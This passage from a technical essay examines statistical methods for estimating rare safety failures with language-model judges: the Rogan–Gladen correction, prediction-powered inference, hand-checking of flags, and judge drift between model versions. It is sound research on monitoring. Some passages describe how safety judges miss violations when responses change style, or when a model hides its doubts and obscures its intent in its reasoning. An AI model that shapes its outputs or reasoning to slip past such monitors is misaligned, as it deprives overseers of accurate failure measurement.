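The judge's errors make the fivefold rise look like a 1.6-fold rise, and by the difference formula, detecting it would take about 9,300 responses from each version instead of 2,900. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the judge's labels can be trusted. A judge that never flagged anything would label 99.9% of the old version's responses correctly, compared with 99.5% for this judge.

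Labeling errors also affect the other approaches. On an enriched set where the true rates are 2% and 10%, the same judge would report 2.3% and 9.5%, a much smaller distortion. But difficult prompts probably produce more borderline responses, and therefore more false flags. Weighting the results back to real use also magnifies false flags on ordinary prompts, just as it magnifies real failures on those prompts.

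Wrong flags can distort the estimate more when failures are amplified. In the earlier example, a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and an altered version gives one 20% of the time, so a refusal has a weight of 0.9999/0.8, or 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in a sample of 500 responses, the estimated failure rate rises by 25 per 10,000. In monitoring, a CUSUM tuned to the two flag rates would need roughly four times as many responses to raise an alarm.

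### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *a* the flag rate. Flags come from real failures and from clean responses, so:

*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Rearranging gives *a* − *f* = *p*(*s* − *f*), and therefore:

*p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

For the old version, this is (0.005895 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.001, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. The developer estimates *s* and *f* from a calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled. If the judge labels *n* other responses, and the calibration set has *m*₀ clean responses and *m*₁ failures, the variance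 of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁]/(*s* − *f*)²

When *p* is small, the last term in the brackets is close to zero, because an error in the estimated sensitivity changes a low rate by only a fraction of that rate. An error in the estimated false-positive rate changes the result by almost the full size of the error. With 100,000 machine labels, 1,000 clean calibration responses and 100 failures, the standard error for the old version is 2.5 per 1,000, more than twice the rate itself. About 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty in *f*.

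The correction can even give a negative failure rate. The judge should wrongly flag five of the 1,000 clean responses on average. If it flags six or more, the estimated false-positive rate exceeds the old version's flag rate, and the corrected failure rate falls below zero. This would happen 38% of the time, and more machine labels wouldn't make it less likely.

More human labels would help, but at this false-positive rate they are better used to count failures directly. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 per 1,000 would take about 99,000 hand-labelled clean responses. Labelling that many random responses, without using the judge at all, would give a standard error of 0.10 per 1,000. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for the correction to be more precise than a human count of the same size. At one failure in 1,000 and 90% sensitivity, this condition requires a false-positive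 rate below about 0.07%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None met the condition, even though win rates are much closer to 50% than violation rates are.

Calibration sets in current use are far too small for rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. In the 164-pair calibration set, GPT-5.4 wrongly labeled three of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so its false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be adequate for a common property but would be useless for one found in 0.1% of cases.

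To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-positive rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to confirm that 29,956 responses are clean, and the judge would have to flag none of them. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the flag rates in the running example would be 0.10% and 0.46%, an apparent 4.6-fold rise. But for a violation that occurs in five of every 100,000 responses, false flags would still outnumber correct ones. Keeping the false-positive rate to a tenth of that violation's rate would require a bound of one in 200,000, and about 600,000 clean responses to establish it.

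### Checking every flag by hand

Having people check only the responses the judge flags takes much less work than having them check every response. For 100,000 responses from each version, they would read about 1,540 instead of 200,000. If they label them correctly, they confirm 90 failures for the old version and 450 for the new, which restores the fivefold ratio without needing to know the judge's false-positive rate.

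Reviewers' mistakes distort the counts less here because real failures are common among the flagged responses. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the incorrectly flagged responses, the counts would be 115 and 475, and the ratio would be 4.1. If the same reviewers read random responses and wrongly labeled 5% of the acceptable ones as failures, they would record about 50 false failures for every real one.

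Checking flagged responses doesn't find the failures the judge missed. In this example, both rates would be a tenth too low, but their ratio would be right because the judge misses the same share of failures in both versions. To estimate the missed failures, people also have to read a random sample of unflagged responses. This is hard because only about one in 10,000 of the old version's unflagged responses is a failure. A sample of 3,000 would have a 74% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the zero-event bound would still allow up to 99 missed failures per 100,000 responses, more than the 90 confirmed.

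A developer can reduce the problem by loosening the judge's threshold so that it flags more responses. If this raised sensitivity to 99% and the false-positive rate to 2%, people would have to read about 2,100 flagged responses per 100,000, but the judge would miss only one in 100 of the old version's failures.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, though people found 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags, there was nothing to check by hand, and the Rogan–Gladen formula can't give a rate above zero. The gate missed the defects mostly because it didn't use the language-model judge's notes. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. This was one company's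 small study of an unusual gate, but it is a good reason to test the whole labelling system, including how it records the judge's verdicts.

People miss defects too. Two annotators independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on eight. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that their human count is a minimum. For rare violations, at least two people should read each sampled response.

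### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from a machine judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The developer calculates the judge's flag rate on the large set, then subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeded the human rate on the small set. If the small set is a random sample and the human labels are right, the result is unbiased however bad the judge is.

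An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine labels a weight λ:

estimated rate = human rate on the small set + λ × (flag rate on the large set − flag rate on the small set)

With λ at 1 this is the original method, and with λ at 0 it ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the variance of each method. Applied to the old version, with 10,000 random human labels, a million machine labels and 90% sensitivity, they give these standard errors per 1,000 responses, for a true rate of 1.0:

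| Method | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.29 | 0.14 |

With the first judge, the million machine labels add little. PPI++ gives them a weight of 0.15, and the 10,000 human labels become about as informative as 11,600 human labels alone. With the second judge, the human labels become about as informative as 50,000. These figures are approximate because 10,000 random responses contain only about ten real failures.

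The developer could get a more precise estimate from the same 10,000 human labels by using the judge's flags to choose which responses to label. The first judge flags about 5,900 of the million responses. Labeling all of those and 4,100 random unflagged responses gives a standard error of about 0.16, roughly half that of PPI++. Two-thirds of the time, though, the unflagged sample would contain no failures, and the developer would have to use a zero-event bound for the unflagged responses.

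Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the traffic under test, while Rogan–Gladen doesn't. A developer would naturally create this imbalance by adding known failures to the calibration set to measure the judge's sensitivity. But Rogan–Gladen needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets, and those rates may change when the model changes.

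### When the judge's mistakes change with the model

If the judge has the same sensitivity (*s*) and false-positive rate (*f*) on both versions, the difference between their flag rates is (*s* − *f*) times the difference between their true failure rates. If the judge is also better than guessing (*s* > *f*), the flag rate moves in the right direction on average, but false positives make the ratio of flag rates understate a rise. Neither result is guaranteed if the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate differs between versions.

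Suppose the true rate stays at 0.1%, but the new version writes in a style that raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.86%. The flag rate rises from 0.59% to 0.95%, the same increase that a fivefold rise in failures alone would cause. If the true rate does rise fivefold but the false-positive rate falls to 0.14%, the flag rate stays at 0.59%.

Several experiments have found shifts much larger than these:

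- *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite responses as stories, which barely affected human labels. Three safety judges missed more of the unsafe responses, with increases of 12 to 24 percentage points, and a fourth judge's false-positive rate rose by six points.
- Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, left 600 replies unchanged and added fixed text before or after them. Most of the eight judges barely moved, but changes of tone alone reversed up to 2.1% of the verdicts of the vulnerable ones.
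- *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) asked judges to pick the safer of two responses. Apologetic wording shifted the results by more than 10 percentage points for the most sensitive judges, while extra length shifted them by less than 2.5 for all of them.

These tests deliberately changed style and used mostly harmful or sensitive material. Successive versions of a model usually differ less in style, and most ordinary traffic is easier to judge. But a shift of 0.36 percentage points was enough in the example, and none of these tests was designed to rule out effects that small on ordinary responses.

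*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration set for two models can reverse their ranking. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With that judge, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Separate corrections gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate calibration correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

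The judge was very poor, so this is an extreme case. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, which is *s* − *f*, for each model, along with the difference in J between models. This is sensible for common outcomes but isn't sensitive enough for rare failures. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.895, which looks excellent, but the change in its false-positive rate that produced an apparent fivefold rise would lower J by only 0.0036. The narrowest of Fiedler's four published intervals for a difference in J was about 60 times as wide as that.

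Hand-checking the flags from both versions removes most of this danger, because only differences in sensitivity can then distort the comparison. If a storytelling style cut sensitivity from 90% to 66%, a fivefold rise in failures would still appear as a 3.7-fold rise. Sensitivity would have to fall to 18% to hide the rise completely.

A fall that large is most plausible for violations that the judge detects by reading the model's private reasoning. Williams and colleagues define "fabricated facts" as presenting information as true when the reasoning indicates that it isn't. If an update makes a model stop writing down its doubts, the measured rate falls even if the model invents just as much. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. Hiding the reasoning from the judge only slightly worsened the average WildChat forecast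 of misaligned behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A developer could label responses from both versions with and without the reasoning. If the two rate ratios differ sharply, the update may have changed the model's reasoning more than its conduct.

#### One frozen judge for both versions

If the judge changes between model versions, the measured failure rate may change even if the model's behavior doesn't. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they mostly follow their own idea of what is unsafe, even when instructed to use another definition. A new judge may therefore apply a different rule under the same written instructions. The instructions should stay fixed too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy without changing its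 meaning reversed 7.6% of one judge's verdicts, beyond its normal inconsistency. Five judges changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of their verdicts when they repeated the same task at a temperature of 0.

Developers should therefore store the old version's responses and relabel them together with the new version's, using the same judge, instructions and settings, rather than compare new labels with a rate from an old report. Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's scores on difficult prompts because the judges had changed since its system card. A judge must eventually be replaced, since it will miss new slang and new ways of evading rules, and both versions' responses should then be relabelled with the new judge.

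### How far a frozen judge is enough

OpenAI's published rates are the most important case, because many are only a few per 100,000. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking judges with fixed instructions to label every version's responses. They say OpenAI had already validated these judges for its system cards, but they don't report the judges' sensitivity or false-positive rates.

There is a good argument that the comparisons are still informative. A judge can't have more false flags than total flags, and this one flagged fewer than one in 100,000 of GPT-5.2's responses for extremism, so its false-positive rate on those responses was at most about three in 100,000, allowing for sampling error. If the false-positive rate was the same for GPT-5.4, false flags can't explain the rise to 4.6 per 100,000, and the true ratio between the two models' rates was probably at least as large as the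 measured one. Model rankings can also stay mostly the same when the judge changes. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced their judge with one based on o3, an older OpenAI model, only five of 105 pairs among 15 models changed order.

That test is weaker support than it looks, because both judges came from OpenAI and may share mistakes. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. The test also ranked whole models and did not measure changes in one rare violation. Zhou and colleagues found that judges disagreed about which model was safest, and that the ranking was unstable even before they added any text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's responses become less reliable on another's, although it studied adversarial attacks, which distort responses more than ordinary use does.

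The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts doesn't show that the labels are correct either, because the same judge labelled both the simulated and the real responses. If it missed four-fifths of violations in both, the forecasts would look just as accurate, but every true rate would be about five times the published one. Labels from a fixed judge are therefore reasonable evidence about the direction of a large change, but the absolute rates are best read as how often the judge flags a response.

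### What published validation would settle it

Checking the flags would take fairly little work. At the published rates, GPT-5.4's 700,000 sampled responses contain about 10,000 flags across the 20 categories. Two reviewers who don't know which version wrote each response could read 200 flags per category, or all of them where there are fewer. They would read at most 4,000 responses per version and could estimate the share of flags in each category that are real failures to within about seven percentage points. Extremism has only about 32 flags from GPT-5.4 and two from GPT-5.2.

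Measuring missed failures is harder. Reviewers would have to read about 60,000 random unflagged responses to rule out a rate of five missed failures per 100,000. A developer could instead use difficult prompts to collect 100 human-confirmed failures from each version, then count how many the judge flags. If the judge caught 90 from each, its sensitivities to the two versions would probably be within about 10% of each other, easily close enough to detect a fivefold change in the failure rate. Reviewers have to find these failures without the judge's help, or the sample will leave out the kinds the judge misses. For false claims about tools, they could compare the model's statements with the record of what the tools returned, which doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. This method still assumes that the judge detects failures equally well in ordinary conversations, where they may be subtler.

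For each violation and version, the developer would then publish the confirmed share of flags and the sensitivity, with intervals and exact counts. Checking flags from real traffic requires people to read users' conversations, which privacy commitments may restrict. Outside researchers could run the same check on responses to the WildChat conversations, which are already public.
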